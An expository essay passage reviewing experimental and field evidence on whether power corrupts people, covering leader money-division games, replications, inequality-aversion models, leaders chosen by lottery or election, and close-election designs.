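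Khademi and colleagues compared the recall task with real power in an online experiment with about 1,630 people. To create real power, they formed groups of seven. One member divided five lottery tickets among five others and could not keep any, while the seventh only watched. They compared the people who divided tickets with those who watched. This is better than a comparison with subordinates, because the watchers were not under anyone's power. In a pilot, people who recalled having power and people who divided tickets said they felt about equally powerful.

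At the end, participants chose from a list what they thought the study was about and said what they expected the researchers to find. In the recall groups, 39% correctly guessed that the researchers expected power to increase risk-taking, compared with 20% in the ticket groups. When researchers asked people how powerful they felt and then measured their behaviour, as is common, the share who guessed correctly also roughly doubled.

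Power had little effect on risk-taking. It raised people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale. It made no detectable difference when they could win or lose money, either by inflating a virtual balloon that might burst or by choosing between a gamble and a sure sum.

This is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask powerful people to describe themselves. It is weaker evidence that demand effects produced the earlier findings, because the effect of power did not differ significantly between the recall task and the tickets. People can also guess a hypothesis without acting on it. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, researchers gave participants explicit hints in three experiments, including a dictator game, and found no sign that the hints changed what people did.

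Low stakes are a separate problem. People who imagine or remember power usually make no decision with real consequences for anyone, and many studies rely on self-reports. The management researcher Foulk, for example, describes a field experiment that made employees feel powerful on some working days but not others. On the powerful days, they reported treating their co-workers more abusively and experiencing more rudeness from others. They may have behaved worse, or they may have become readier to notice or admit bad behaviour, and we can't tell which from their own reports.

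Some priming results have also failed to replicate. Two experiments, one on golf and one on darts, had found that people who felt powerful played better, but *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* concluded that power may have little or no effect on such skills. Erin Heerey and Thandiwe Gilder suspected that experimenters who knew which participants were supposed to feel powerful might unintentionally treat them differently. They tested this in five experiments, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results* reports their work as a possible explanation of why some priming effects appear in one laboratory but not another.

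Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the recall task in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. They argue that the effect of recalling power depends on how easily the memory comes to mind, which could explain some of the failures. If so, researchers have to be careful not to reintroduce selection. People who easily remember having power have probably had more of it, so comparing them with people who struggle to remember any is no longer a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

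Joris Lammers, the first author of that defence, had earlier worked with Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who turned out in 2011 to have invented data for dozens of papers. The two of them and Adam Galinsky published a well-known paper on power and hypocrisy in 2010. In one of its experiments, powerful participants condemned other people's cheating more than powerless participants did, but also cheated more themselves. Lammers has said that all his work on power was cleared by the committee investigating Stapel, because he or colleagues other than Stapel had collected the data. The known fraud is therefore not a reason to reject that paper's findings, although successful replications by other people would be more reassuring than a committee's clearance.

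### More followers and more options

Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 students from three business school classes in Switzerland and randomly assigned 162 to be leaders and the rest to be followers. Each leader made one decision about how much real money the leader and their followers would earn, and the followers had no say. The followers sat in the same room, but the leaders did not know which people were their followers.

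Chance also decided how much power each leader had. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some could choose among three ways of dividing the money, while others had a fourth. In points, worth $5.60 per hundred, the options were:

| Option | Leader | Follower, if there is one | Each follower, if there are three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
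| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (fourth option) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The leaders' instructions labelled the first option as the default but did not call any option prosocial or antisocial. Compared with the default, the antisocial option gave the leader 50 more points and reduced the followers' combined points by 60. The very antisocial option gave the leader 150 more and reduced the followers' combined points by 180. These totals were the same for one follower as for three, so a leader with three followers harmed each of them less.

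Bendahan and colleagues estimated how likely leaders in each group were to choose an antisocial or very antisocial option, after adjusting for age, sex and the class the students came from. The figure was 39% with one follower and three options, 61% with three followers and three options, 59% with one follower and four options, and 78% with three followers and four options. Adding two followers had about the same effect as adding one option, and leaders with both were about twice as likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense as leaders with neither.

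Demand effects are an unlikely explanation, because no leader knew that others had more or less power and the instructions did not mention power. To check that the situations differed in power, Bendahan and colleagues showed one of them to each of 90 other students, who rated the leader's power on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 4.7 with one follower and three options, 5.2 with three followers, and 5.8 with three followers and the fourth option.

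Every leader in the experiment had complete control over at least one person's pay, so the results show the effect of having more power, not of going from no power to some. The results are also averages for business students of about 21, and nobody recorded which of them wanted to lead. MacLellan cites earlier research in which business students were more Machiavellian than practising managers, and less willing than nurses to contribute to a common fund. Nurses might have responded differently to the fourth option.

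### Leaders who broke their own rule

The first experiment measured greed but did not establish that the leaders broke a norm. Bendahan and colleagues added a norm in a second experiment with 240 students, 168 of whom became leaders. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81% chose the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3.3% the antisocial one. The researchers told everyone the result before the game began.

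The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All of them started with one follower and three options, and the 96 low-power leaders kept these throughout. The 72 high-power leaders, whom the researchers had picked at random, got two more followers in the second stage and the very antisocial option in the third. The leaders earned $59 on average, so the stakes were higher than in a typical laboratory game.

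Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the antisocial option. Among those who had said so, 47% of low-power leaders never chose an antisocial option in the second and third stages, compared with 19% of high-power leaders. A fairer test of character may be whether people mostly behaved well. The gap on that test is similar, with 80% of low-power leaders and 48% of high-power leaders making an antisocial choice less than half the time.

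These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of power, because the future high-power leaders happened to behave a little worse from the start. In the first stage, when everyone had the same power, the researchers' model put the chance of making no antisocial choices at 40% for the future high-power leaders and 50% for the others. This difference was small enough to be due to chance. The change over time avoids the problem:

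| Chance of making antisocial choices | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five choices, high-power leaders | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| All five choices, low-power leaders | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| No choices, high-power leaders | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| No choices, low-power leaders | 50% | 51% | 49% |

By the third stage, high-power leaders were 19 percentage points more likely than at the start to choose selfishly every time. Low-power leaders had hardly changed, so practice alone does not explain the increase. Most of it came in the third stage, when high-power leaders received the very antisocial option. The change in the second stage, when they received more followers, was only marginally significant.

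About seven weeks before the game, the students had answered a personality questionnaire with questions about honesty. Leaders who scored as honest made fewer antisocial choices in the first stage, but when Bendahan and colleagues gave them more power, their behaviour worsened about as much as other leaders' did. Leaders who had acted selfishly in an earlier game started out worse, but the effect of power on them was not detectably different. Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone, and Mead (2018) has proposed that it corrupts such people by increasing their sense of entitlement.

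The finding about honesty seems to conflict with *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012), which found that feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour only in people with a weak moral identity, meaning people for whom being moral is not an important part of how they see themselves. But feeling powerful and being powerful may have different effects, and a person can be honest without thinking much about being moral. The result from Bendahan and colleagues is also less certain than it sounds. Their figures are compatible with power having an effect up to about 30% smaller on a leader whose honesty is well above average, so honesty may have given leaders some protection even though it did not make them immune.

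### A partial replication

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) tested students at another European university with the first experiment's payoffs in euros. They analysed the choices of 149 leaders. They also gave the leaders a test of moral reasoning after telling them about their power and before asking them to divide the money.

The fourth option again made leaders more selfish. By a simple count, 51% of leaders with four options chose an antisocial or very antisocial one, compared with 25% of leaders with three. The number of followers made no difference. Among leaders with three options, 24% of those with one follower and 26% of those with three followers chose an antisocial option.

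Giurge and colleagues suggest that the setting may explain why they could not replicate the effect of followers. The Swiss students had made their choices in large classes, while the students in the later study came to a laboratory in small groups. Leaders in these small groups may have been more aware of how helpless their followers were, and people sometimes treat a completely powerless person more generously than one with a little power.

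Assignment was also less random in this experiment, because the number of followers a leader had depended partly on how many people turned up to the session. Leaders with three followers were also more likely to be taking part for course credit as well as money. Giurge and colleagues adjusted for the kind of reward, but the students may have differed in other ways. Their evidence on the number of followers is therefore weaker than the Swiss evidence, but it is enough to make the effect of followers uncertain.

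### Would the same people do this without changing?

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that even honest leaders with acceptable attitudes "rather easily changed their moral perspectives" after experiencing some power. But the researchers measured what leaders did, and did not ask them again afterwards what a responsible leader should do. An opportunity effect, in which new options change behaviour but not values, might produce the same choices.

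The payoffs make it possible to check this, with a calculation that neither Bendahan and colleagues nor Giurge and colleagues made. It uses a standard model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people like money but dislike inequality. A leader who is ahead of the followers has the satisfaction:

U = own pay − β × (own pay − average pay of the followers)

The number β measures how much the leader dislikes being ahead. A leader with a β of 0 cares only about their own pay. If β is 0.5, each point they are ahead bothers them as much as losing half a point of pay. If power did not change people's values, β would stay the same when a leader got more followers or more options.

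A leader in the second Swiss experiment whose β is 0.5 would choose the prosocial option at first, when she has one follower. The default pays her 100 and the follower 70, which is worth 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 85 to her. The prosocial option pays both of them 90 and is worth 90. The antisocial option pays her 150 and the follower 10, which is worth 150 − 0.5 × 140 = 80.

Now she has three followers. The antisocial option still pays her 150, but each follower gets 50, because three people share the loss. It is worth 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 100 to her, so she takes it. When the very antisocial option becomes available, it pays her 250 and each follower 10. It is worth 250 − 0.5 × 240 = 130 to her, so she takes that instead. She has gone from sharing equally to taking as much as she can, though her values have not changed.

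The same calculation gives the value of β below which taking is worthwhile. With low power, the antisocial option beats the prosocial one if 150 − 140β is more than 90, so β must be below 0.43. The threshold rises to 0.60 with three followers, and to 0.67 if the leader also has the fourth option. Leaders whose β is between 0.43 and 0.67 would therefore start to take as their power grew. The calculation can't show how many such leaders there were, but it predicts a rise in selfish choices among people who had not changed.

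It fits the timing less well. The threshold rises by 0.17 when leaders get more followers and by only 0.07 when they get the fourth option, but most of the change in behaviour came with the fourth option. This could still happen if many leaders had a β just above 0.60.

The first Swiss experiment is a harder test because it varied followers and options separately. This table compares both laboratories' results with what we would expect if leaders' values had not changed. The higher the threshold, the more leaders should choose selfishly.

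| Leader's power | Selfish share, Bendahan and colleagues | Selfish share, Giurge and colleagues | Threshold if leaders dislike being ahead | Threshold if leaders care about followers' total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

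For a leader with one follower, adding the fourth option moves the threshold for β, the dislike of being ahead, only from 0.43 to 0.44. This very antisocial option pays the leader much more but leaves the follower with almost nothing, and the two effects nearly cancel out. If β were fixed, hardly anyone should have changed their choice. Instead, the selfish share rose from 39% to 59% in the Swiss experiment and from 24% to 53% in the later one. A fixed β can explain why more followers led to more selfishness in Switzerland, but it can't explain the effect of adding the fourth option, which is the only effect that both laboratories found.

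The predictions depend on what leaders care about. The last column assumes that a leader gives a fixed weight to the followers' total points. Such a leader has more reason to be generous when there are more followers, because giving up ten points benefits one follower by 20 points but three followers by 60 in total. The threshold therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.50 when a leader with three options gets more followers, and selfish choices should become rarer. In Switzerland they became more common, which suggests that leaders thought about the harm to each person and not about the total. Bendahan and colleagues mention this possibility and compare it to raiding public funds, where each taxpayer loses very little.

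### The pull of the fourth option

Bendahan and colleagues proposed a model in which a leader's discomfort grows in proportion to how far she breaks the norm. A leader with three options could already break it, and would have done so if her discomfort per point were low enough. A fourth option would let her take more, but it would not lead a leader who had kept the norm to break it unless her discomfort per point fell. On this model, the rise in selfish choices is evidence that power changed the leaders.

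But discomfort may not grow in proportion. Suppose a leader minds doing anything selfish at all, and it would take 100 points to make up for the guilt. She turns down a gain of 50 and accepts a gain of 150. The fourth option corrupts her conduct in the sense that she now takes the money, but she would have been willing to accept that much before the researchers offered it. She is like the clerk who takes a kickback once somebody offers a large enough one.

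A leader who feels the same guilt about any selfish choice should, if she acts selfishly, choose the very antisocial option, because it pays her most. But of the 37 leaders with four options who chose selfishly in the later experiment, 21 chose the milder antisocial option. Leaders with a fixed dislike of being ahead should not have chosen it either, because with these payoffs, any such leader who prefers the milder option to the prosocial one should prefer the very antisocial option to both.

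The milder option may have been attractive because it was no longer the worst. People often avoid extremes and choose something in between. When a leader has three options, the antisocial one is the greediest. Adding a fourth, greedier option makes the same choice look moderate, even though it takes just as much from the follower. The leader may therefore choose it without any change in her values.

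Giurge and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it. They reasoned that if it were right, adding the fourth option would have made the milder one much more popular, and few people would have chosen the very antisocial one. But the milder option's share rose only from 25% to 29%, and 22% of leaders with four options chose the very antisocial one. These results don't rule the explanation out, because some leaders who would otherwise have chosen the milder option probably chose the very antisocial one instead, and others may have replaced them in choosing the milder one. Each leader chose only once, so we can't tell how many choices the fourth option changed.

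Both research teams suggest better tests. For leaders with three options, Giurge and colleagues would replace the milder antisocial choice with the very antisocial one, so that these leaders have only one selfish option. Bendahan and colleagues would keep a leader's relationship with one follower the same, including the options and payoffs, and add power over other people elsewhere. If the leader then treated the first follower worse, the cause could not be new options or harm being spread more thinly.

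### Moral judgement outside the game

Giurge and colleagues' test of moral reasoning comes closer to measuring a change of disposition, because power gave the leaders no extra options in it. The leaders read three dilemmas. In one, a doctor must decide whether to give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. In the others, students consider occupying a university building to protest against a war, and an employer considers hiring a man from a minority that the community is prejudiced against. For each dilemma, the leaders ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. Their score was the percentage of these that appealed to principles such as justice and the common good, rather than to self-interest, other people's approval or existing rules.

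The average score was 39. Leaders who had just learned they would control three people scored 6.6 points lower than those who would control one, after adjustment for how the researchers rewarded them. This gap is about half the typical spread between people. The fourth option made no clear difference to the score.

So one kind of power affected only moral reasoning and the other affected only behaviour. If power made these leaders selfish by lowering their principles, the same leaders should have shown both effects. Giurge and colleagues report suggestive evidence of an indirect path, in which having more followers led to less principled reasoning, which led to more selfish choices. They found it only after their planned model fitted the data poorly, and they advise caution.

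The leaders also scored lower within minutes of learning their role, before they had used their power. Someone deciding how to divide money may still have money in mind when answering a question about a doctor. Nobody tested the leaders again after the experiment, when they no longer had followers, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

In *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences* (2012), Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval asked participants what divisions of money would be fair in several games, including a dictator game. A week later the same people played the games for real money and then answered the questions again. Many had changed their idea of fairness to suit what they had done, mainly those who had behaved more selfishly and had been in a stronger bargaining position. If officials do the same, one who takes advantage of a new opportunity could later come to believe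 it was acceptable, and an effect of opportunity would have become a change of disposition.

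## Does it matter whether power was sought, won or drawn by lot?

In the experiments on dividing pay, experimenters gave students power at random and did not record who wanted it. Outside the laboratory, most people who hold power wanted it and had to beat a rival to get it. People who seek power may respond to it differently from people who don't, and winning power may affect a person differently from receiving the same power by luck.

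Some experiments support each of these ideas, but the evidence is thin, and one of the main findings reversed when another laboratory repeated the experiment. Nobody appears to have run the most direct test, in which researchers would ask people whether they want power, give it to some of them at random, and measure misconduct among both those who wanted it and those who didn't.

### What researchers can learn from a lottery

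Like any random assignment, a lottery removes the selection effect. A draw among everyone gives the average effect of power, and a draw among volunteers gives the effect on seekers. Researchers can get the effects on both seekers and non-seekers from one draw if they ask people beforehand whether they want power, then compare winners with losers within each group.

Such an experiment would have to be large. In the invented population described earlier, 20% of people seek power, and power worsens seekers by 15 percentage points and non-seekers by 5. If 1,000 people took part and half of them got power, there would be only 100 seekers with power and 100 without. The two effects differ by 10 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference would be about 7, so the researchers would probably miss it. They would need about 4,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 2,100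 if they recruited equal numbers of seekers and non-seekers. The experiments by Bendahan and colleagues and by Giurge and colleagues each had fewer than 200 leaders.

Unwilling people may also refuse power. Suppose that 60% of the non-seekers who win the draw accept it, and that winners, including those who refuse, abuse trust at a rate 3 percentage points higher than losers. If the offer changes nothing for those who refuse, power raised the rate among those who accepted by 5 points (3 divided by 0.6). The researchers would learn nothing about what power would have done to the other 40%, who may be the most reluctant.

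### From Basel's professors to a Zurich laboratory

Some states and institutions have used lotteries to choose leaders, often to stop a few families from monopolising power. Classical Athens drew lots for its council, judges and magistrates. Venice alternated lotteries with votes to form the body that elected the Doge, its head of state. From 1718 the University of Basel, where influential families had interfered in appointments, chose professors by lot from shortlists of two or three. This history can't show that lotteries made officials more honest, because the places that used them differed from others in many other ways.

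In *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested a version of Basel's procedure on students in Zurich. They define hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people. In their theory, winning a competition confirms an overconfident person's belief that they are exceptional, which makes them feel free to use others for their own ends. A person who knows that luck helped them win gets no such confirmation.

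The researchers divided 864 students into 144 groups of six, and everyone took a quiz of 30 general-knowledge questions. In 48 groups the best scorer became the leader. In another 48, the researchers drew the leader by lot from the three best scorers, as at Basel. In the last 48, they drew the leader by lot from all six members. Students learned only their own group's selection method.

Each leader then divided money using the four options from the experiments of Bendahan and colleagues, this time with five followers. Compared with the default, the greediest option gave the leader about $16 more and cost the followers about $99 in total. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students had said how a leader ought to divide the money, and the researchers told each group its most common answer. In about 97% of groups, that answer was one of the two unselfish options.

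Berger and colleagues estimated how often overconfident leaders would choose one of the two selfish options. The figure was 42% after a competition, 10% after a lottery among the top three and 32% after a lottery among all six. These are a statistical model's estimates for leaders who overestimated their quiz score by about four answers. The raw counts, which include everyone who overestimated their score by any amount, are similar. The counts for the other leaders follow by subtraction from the totals:

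| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders who chose selfishly | Other leaders who chose selfishly | All leaders who chose selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quiz score | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The last column matters most to an organisation choosing between methods, and it shows almost no difference. Overconfident leaders chosen by a lottery among the top three were less selfish than those chosen by competition, but other leaders were more selfish. Among leaders who were not overconfident, nine of the 23 chosen by this lottery (the middle row) took the greediest option, compared with one of the 20 chosen by competition. For leaders who underestimated their score by about three answers, the model's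 estimates are 55% after the lottery and 15% after a competition. Berger and colleagues call the results for underconfident leaders inconclusive and outside their research question, but an organisation that drew its leaders by lot would get some underconfident leaders too.

The full lottery is also a problem for the theory. Winning it is no evidence of talent at all, so it should have restrained overconfident leaders at least as well as the lottery among the top three. Instead, the overconfident leaders it chose were about as selfish as those who had won a competition. Berger and colleagues suggest that some low scorers exploited their luck, but they did not test this. The numbers are also small, so the difference between 3 in 25 and 6 in 17 could be due to chance.

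Another difficulty is that the students estimated their own scores after learning whether they would lead. Learning that they had beaten five other people gave the competition's winners good reason to raise their estimates. That would explain why 58% of them overestimated their scores, compared with 52% of the leaders drawn from the top three and 35% of those drawn from everyone. If so, the method of appointment partly determined who counted as overconfident. The overconfident leaders in the three rows may then have been different kinds of people from the start, even though the researchers assigned the methods at random.

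Berger and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that people think a quiz winner deserves more money. They told each of 168 other students about one of the three ways of choosing a leader and gave them the average scores of leaders and followers, then asked which division of the money was most appropriate. Only 7% chose a selfish option for a leader who had won the competition, compared with 11% for a leader chosen by full lottery. So the selfish winners were probably not following a norm that most people accept, although they may have felt that they deserved the money.

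Leaders chosen partly or wholly by luck were less competent. The competition's winners answered 15.5 questions correctly on average, compared with 12.1 for leaders drawn from the top three and 11.8 for those drawn from everyone. Berger and colleagues present a mathematical model in which adding some amount of luck is always better than pure competition. But the model assumes that a partly random method completely removes the trigger for bad behaviour, whereas leaders in their own study were about as selfish under all three methods.

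At most, this experiment gives some reason to think that the effect of power depends on what people believe about how they got it. It compared ways of getting power, but every leader had the same amount, so it can't show how strongly power corrupts. It also didn't compare people who sought power with people who didn't, since all six students took the quiz whether or not they wanted to lead.

### Lotteries for real posts

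Lotteries for real leadership posts are rare. In *Learning to Manage and Managing to Learn*, Anderson and Lu (2017) randomly assigned classroom leadership positions at a Chinese secondary school. Classroom leaders in China have some authority over their classmates. The registration of a newer trial, *Types of Class Cadre Positions and Student Popularity*, lists their duties as managing the classroom, organising activities and helping with particular subjects.

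Leading a class raised pupils' exam scores by about a third of a standard deviation and moved them up about seven percentile points in the rankings. Leaders also became more likely to take the initiative, and their beliefs about what makes people successful changed. Anderson and Lu suspect that classmates tried to win leaders' favour and that leaders mistook this for friendship. But the leaders' popularity was at least partly real, because the first-ranked leaders won more votes in a hypothetical class election.

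These results show that even minor power can change people within a year, partly for the better. They don't show whether it corrupted them, because they don't include honesty or fairness. If a leader studied harder but also started doing favours for friends, the results would show only the improvement. Anderson and Lu also caution that they measured outcomes only in the same school year, and that leadership in politics or at work may have different effects.

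The result appears to be an effect on people who sought power. In *Leadership in early life*, Fan, Xia and Zheng (2025) describe the earlier evidence as coming from students who were intrinsically motivated to lead. Their own trial, in a Chinese primary school, includes all pupils. In 17 classes, pupils take turns as leaders for two weeks each, while in 16 others the teacher chooses leaders as usual. The outcomes include the number of conflicts and social preferences, such as how pupils share with others, which makes the trial more relevant to corruption. Its registration page gives no results.

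Comparing the two kinds of class will show how rotation affects a class as a whole. To learn how leading affects a reluctant child, Fan and colleagues would also need to compare pupils who have already led with classmates who have not yet led. That comparison is as good as a lottery only if the order of turns is random.

India's rotating reservations can look like a lottery for much greater power. The constitution reserves at least a third of village council headships for women, and the reserved headships rotate between villages. Where the order of rotation is random, or unrelated to villages' characteristics, the villages that must elect a woman start out similar to those that need not. Researchers can then estimate how reserving the headship for women affects a village.

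But women choose whether to stand, and voters choose among them, so chance doesn't decide which woman leads. The reserved village and its neighbour both have a head with power, so comparing them mixes the effects of gender, experience and any other differences between the two winners. Afridi, Iversen and Sharan found more administrative lapses in women heads' first year, but this is evidence more about inexperienced leaders than about what power does to a person.

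The rotation could still help answer the causal question. Researchers could list the likely candidates in each village before anyone knew which headships would be reserved. They could then follow the women whose chances improved and the men who lost their chance to stand. Reservation probably also persuades some women to stand who otherwise would not, and these women are more like people who do not seek power than most politicians are.

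### People who want to lead

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues ran an experiment with 555 participants to compare managers who had put themselves forward with managers chosen by lot. Each manager led a three-person team through numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and had to divide up the work, monitor progress and keep the team motivated. *Overconfidence undermines leadership effectiveness* (2024), a summary by the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA), reports that the managers who had put themselves forward did worse. They tended to overestimate their own abilities, especially their social skills.

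A lottery also picks some people who want the job, so the gap between eager and reluctant managers may be larger than the one this experiment measured. But the experiment measured performance, and assigning tasks badly is not corruption. Its result supports choosing managers for their skills, which worked better than relying on ambition. It does not show whether the eager managers would have taken more money for themselves.

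Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, measured how much people want power by charging them for it. Two players each started with $12.30. One could spend up to $2 on power over the other's earnings, and the more she spent, the more she could raise or lower them. If each dollar bought up to $3 of change, for example, a player who spent $1 could leave the other with anything from $9.30 to $15.30. She could never increase her own earnings, so she had no selfish financial reason to buy power.

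Gidseg sorted people by what they did over several rounds:

| Type | Share of participants | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 28% | Bought power and never reduced a partner's earnings |
| Capricious | 37% | Raised a partner's earnings at least once and reduced them at least once |
| Malevolent | 10% | Bought power and never raised a partner's earnings |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once or not at all |

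Many people bought more power than they used, and many spent just as much in a version of the game where they could change only their partner's points, which were worth nothing. Gidseg concludes that they valued having the choice for its own sake. Benevolent people also liked having power, and participants with more agreeable personalities tended to spend more on it, so wanting power in this game was a poor sign of how someone would use it.

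Gidseg suggests that the people who hardly ever bought power may be the best ones to hold it. About a third of them bought it once, and they then raised their partner's earnings, a larger change than any other type made. But this result rests on one purchase each by about 8% of all participants. They had also sought power in that round, perhaps because it was a good opportunity to help someone.

Another part of the experiment provides better evidence. In it, people chose between two outcomes for themselves and a partner without having to buy the right to choose. Those who rarely bought power in the buying game were the least likely to pick an outcome that was worse for both players. This suggests that people who don't seek power may use it less destructively. But this is a selection effect, because Gidseg did not test whether having power changed anyone. Players in the buying game also could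 not enrich themselves, so the game provides evidence about kindness and spite but not about corruption for personal gain.

The psychologists Jon Maner and Nicole Mead came closer to showing that power affects some people more than others. In five experiments published in 2010, they studied how leaders who wanted to dominate others treated their groups. Most leaders served the group. But when their position was insecure, leaders with a strong desire for dominance withheld useful information from the group and sidelined its most skilled member, who might have replaced them. Leaders with little desire for dominance didn't do this, and the dominant ones didn't either when their group was competing against another.

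We would expect this if power affects seekers more than non-seekers. But Maner and Mead mainly compared secure with insecure power, so their comparison shows how the threat of losing power affects people who want to dominate. Those people may also differ from other leaders in ways that nobody measured. And people can seek a post for its salary, or to improve a school, without wanting to dominate anyone.

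### Leaders who owe their position to a voter

Elected leaders may behave differently from leaders chosen by lot because they feel grateful to the people who voted for them. In *Does "being chosen to lead" induce non-selfish behavior?*, Drazen and Ozbay (2019) tested this idea with 120 students at the University of Maryland, in groups of two candidates and one citizen. In some sessions the citizen elected one of the candidates, and in others the computer picked one at random.

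In each of 20 rounds, the computer drew a new favourite policy for every player, a number from 0 to 100. The leader chose the policy for the group, and each player earned 100 units minus the distance between that policy and their favourite. If the leader's favourite is 40, the citizen's is 60 and the losing candidate's is 20, choosing 40 earns the leader 100 and the others 80 each. Choosing 45 earns her 95, the citizen 85 and the losing candidate 75.

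Elected leaders gave up some of their own earnings in this way in 40% of rounds, compared with 25% for leaders picked at random. They also moved further from their favourite policy, by an average of 4.7 points compared with 2.3. Elected leaders who moved favoured the citizen who had elected them over the losing candidate, while randomly picked leaders did not clearly favour either. Elected leaders rewarded the citizens who chose them even though those citizens had given up nothing to vote and had usually just picked the candidate closer to their own position.

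Voters knew only the candidates' favourite policies, so they could not have picked out the kinder ones. Drazen and Ozbay therefore attribute the difference to being elected.

The journal that accepted the paper had a laboratory in Valencia, Spain, repeat the experiment, and the result was reversed. In *A Journal-Based Replication of “Being Chosen to Lead”*, Drazen, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2019) report that elected leaders acted unselfishly in 53% of rounds and randomly picked leaders in 69%. Most of this difference arose in the last ten rounds, when the elected leaders became much more selfish.

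According to Drazen and colleagues, both results may be statistical noise, or students in Spain and the United States may feel differently about repaying a favour. Drazen and Ozbay prefer the cultural explanation. Some earlier research found differences in reciprocity between Spain and other rich countries, but nobody predicted the reversal.

Both results are also less certain than they look. Each experiment's 800 or so decisions came from only 80 candidates in eight sessions, and everyone in a session had the same method of selection. The main significance tests nevertheless treat the decisions as independent. If we simply add the two experiments together, elected leaders were unselfish in 46% of rounds and randomly picked leaders in 47%. On this evidence, being elected has no reliable effect on generosity in this game.

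Other experiments suggest that chosen leaders repay the people who chose them. Drazen and Ozbay describe one by Brandts and colleagues (2006), in which one of three people chose which of the other two would divide a sum of money. Chosen dividers gave away more than randomly selected ones, and were most generous to the person who had chosen them. But participants saw one another's answers to a personality questionnaire before the choice, so the choosers may have picked kinder dividers.

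Grossman (2014) compared elected and appointed leaders of farmers' associations in Uganda. The elected leaders were more generous towards members of their association, but the two groups were equally selfish towards residents who were not members.

Such gratitude doesn't necessarily prevent corruption. In the Maryland game, a leader whose favourite policy lay between the other two could help her voter only at the losing candidate's expense. A mayor who sends road repairs to the streets that voted for her does much the same, and many people would call that favouritism. Being chosen could therefore make a leader less greedy but also less fair to others.

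Dalmia, Drazen and Ozbay (2020), in *Reciprocity versus Reelection*, examined what happens when repaying old supporters could make a leader lose the next election. In their game, one voter decides the first election and a different voter decides the second. Before the second election, the leader divides a sum between the two voters. Some leaders personally gain from what the first voter receives, and others from what the second voter receives.

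Consider a leader whose interests match the second voter's. If she gives x₁ to the first voter and x₂ to the second, the model gives her satisfaction as:

u = x₁^θ · x₂^(1−θ)

Here θ measures her gratitude to the voter who elected her, from 0 (none) to at most 0.5. If she faced no second election, she would do best to give the first voter a share θ of the money, or 30 out of 100 units if θ were 0.3.

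But the second voter sees the division and doesn't know whose interests the leader shares. Giving away 30 units could suggest that the leader is on the first voter's side, so she has a reason to give less. In the laboratory, the wish for re-election limited leaders' generosity to their old voters but did not eliminate it.

The experiment isolates gratitude because the first voter has no say in the second election. In real politics the two sets of voters overlap, so a favour to past supporters may be gratitude, a bid for their votes next time, or both.

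### How power affects people who don't seek it

None of these experiments directly estimates the effect on non-seekers, but those in which chance gave some participants more power than others can be used to set a rough limit. In Giurge and colleagues' experiment, 25% of leaders with three options chose selfishly, compared with 51% of leaders with four. The extra power therefore raised the rate of selfish choices by 26 percentage points. This figure is a weighted average of the effect on students who would have sought the leader's role and the effect on those who would not.

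Suppose a fifth of the students would have sought the extra power. In the most extreme case, it turned every one of them from unselfish to selfish, an effect of 100 points, and they would account for 20 of the 26 points. The other 6 would have to come from the remaining four fifths, an effect of 7.5 points on those students (6 divided by 0.8). If the effect on seekers was 50 points, the effect on non-seekers would be 20.

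If the extra power had no effect on non-seekers, at least 26% of the students must have been seekers. That is quite possible, since nobody asked them whether they wanted power. The 26% figure is also uncertain by about 15 points in either direction. So this calculation makes it doubtful that power corrupts only the people who want it, but doesn't rule it out.

It also covers only mild reluctance. These students had volunteered for an experiment and accepted a role that lasted less than an afternoon. People who would refuse to be mayor almost never become mayor, so there are very few cases showing how the office would affect them.

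## Does winning a close election change politicians?

Nearly all mayors and members of parliament wanted the job, and they weren't chosen at random. But luck more or less decides some very close elections. The close-election design compares narrow winners with narrow losers, and a few researchers have used it to find out whether office makes politicians richer. Winners got richer than losers in Indian states, in Brazilian towns with weak institutions and in the US Congress during the Civil War, but not in Swedish local councils or in Congress in peacetime. This suggests that what politicians gain from office depends heavily on what they can get away with. A study in Zambia measured behaviour directly and found that holding office made politicians more likely to return favours, which can be a virtue but can also make bribery easier.

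### The jump at zero

The researcher starts with each candidate's vote margin, which is the candidate's votes minus the strongest rival's, divided by all votes cast. If one candidate gets 5,050 of 10,000 votes and the only rival gets 4,950, their margins are +1% and −1%. A margin of zero is the cutoff between winning and losing.

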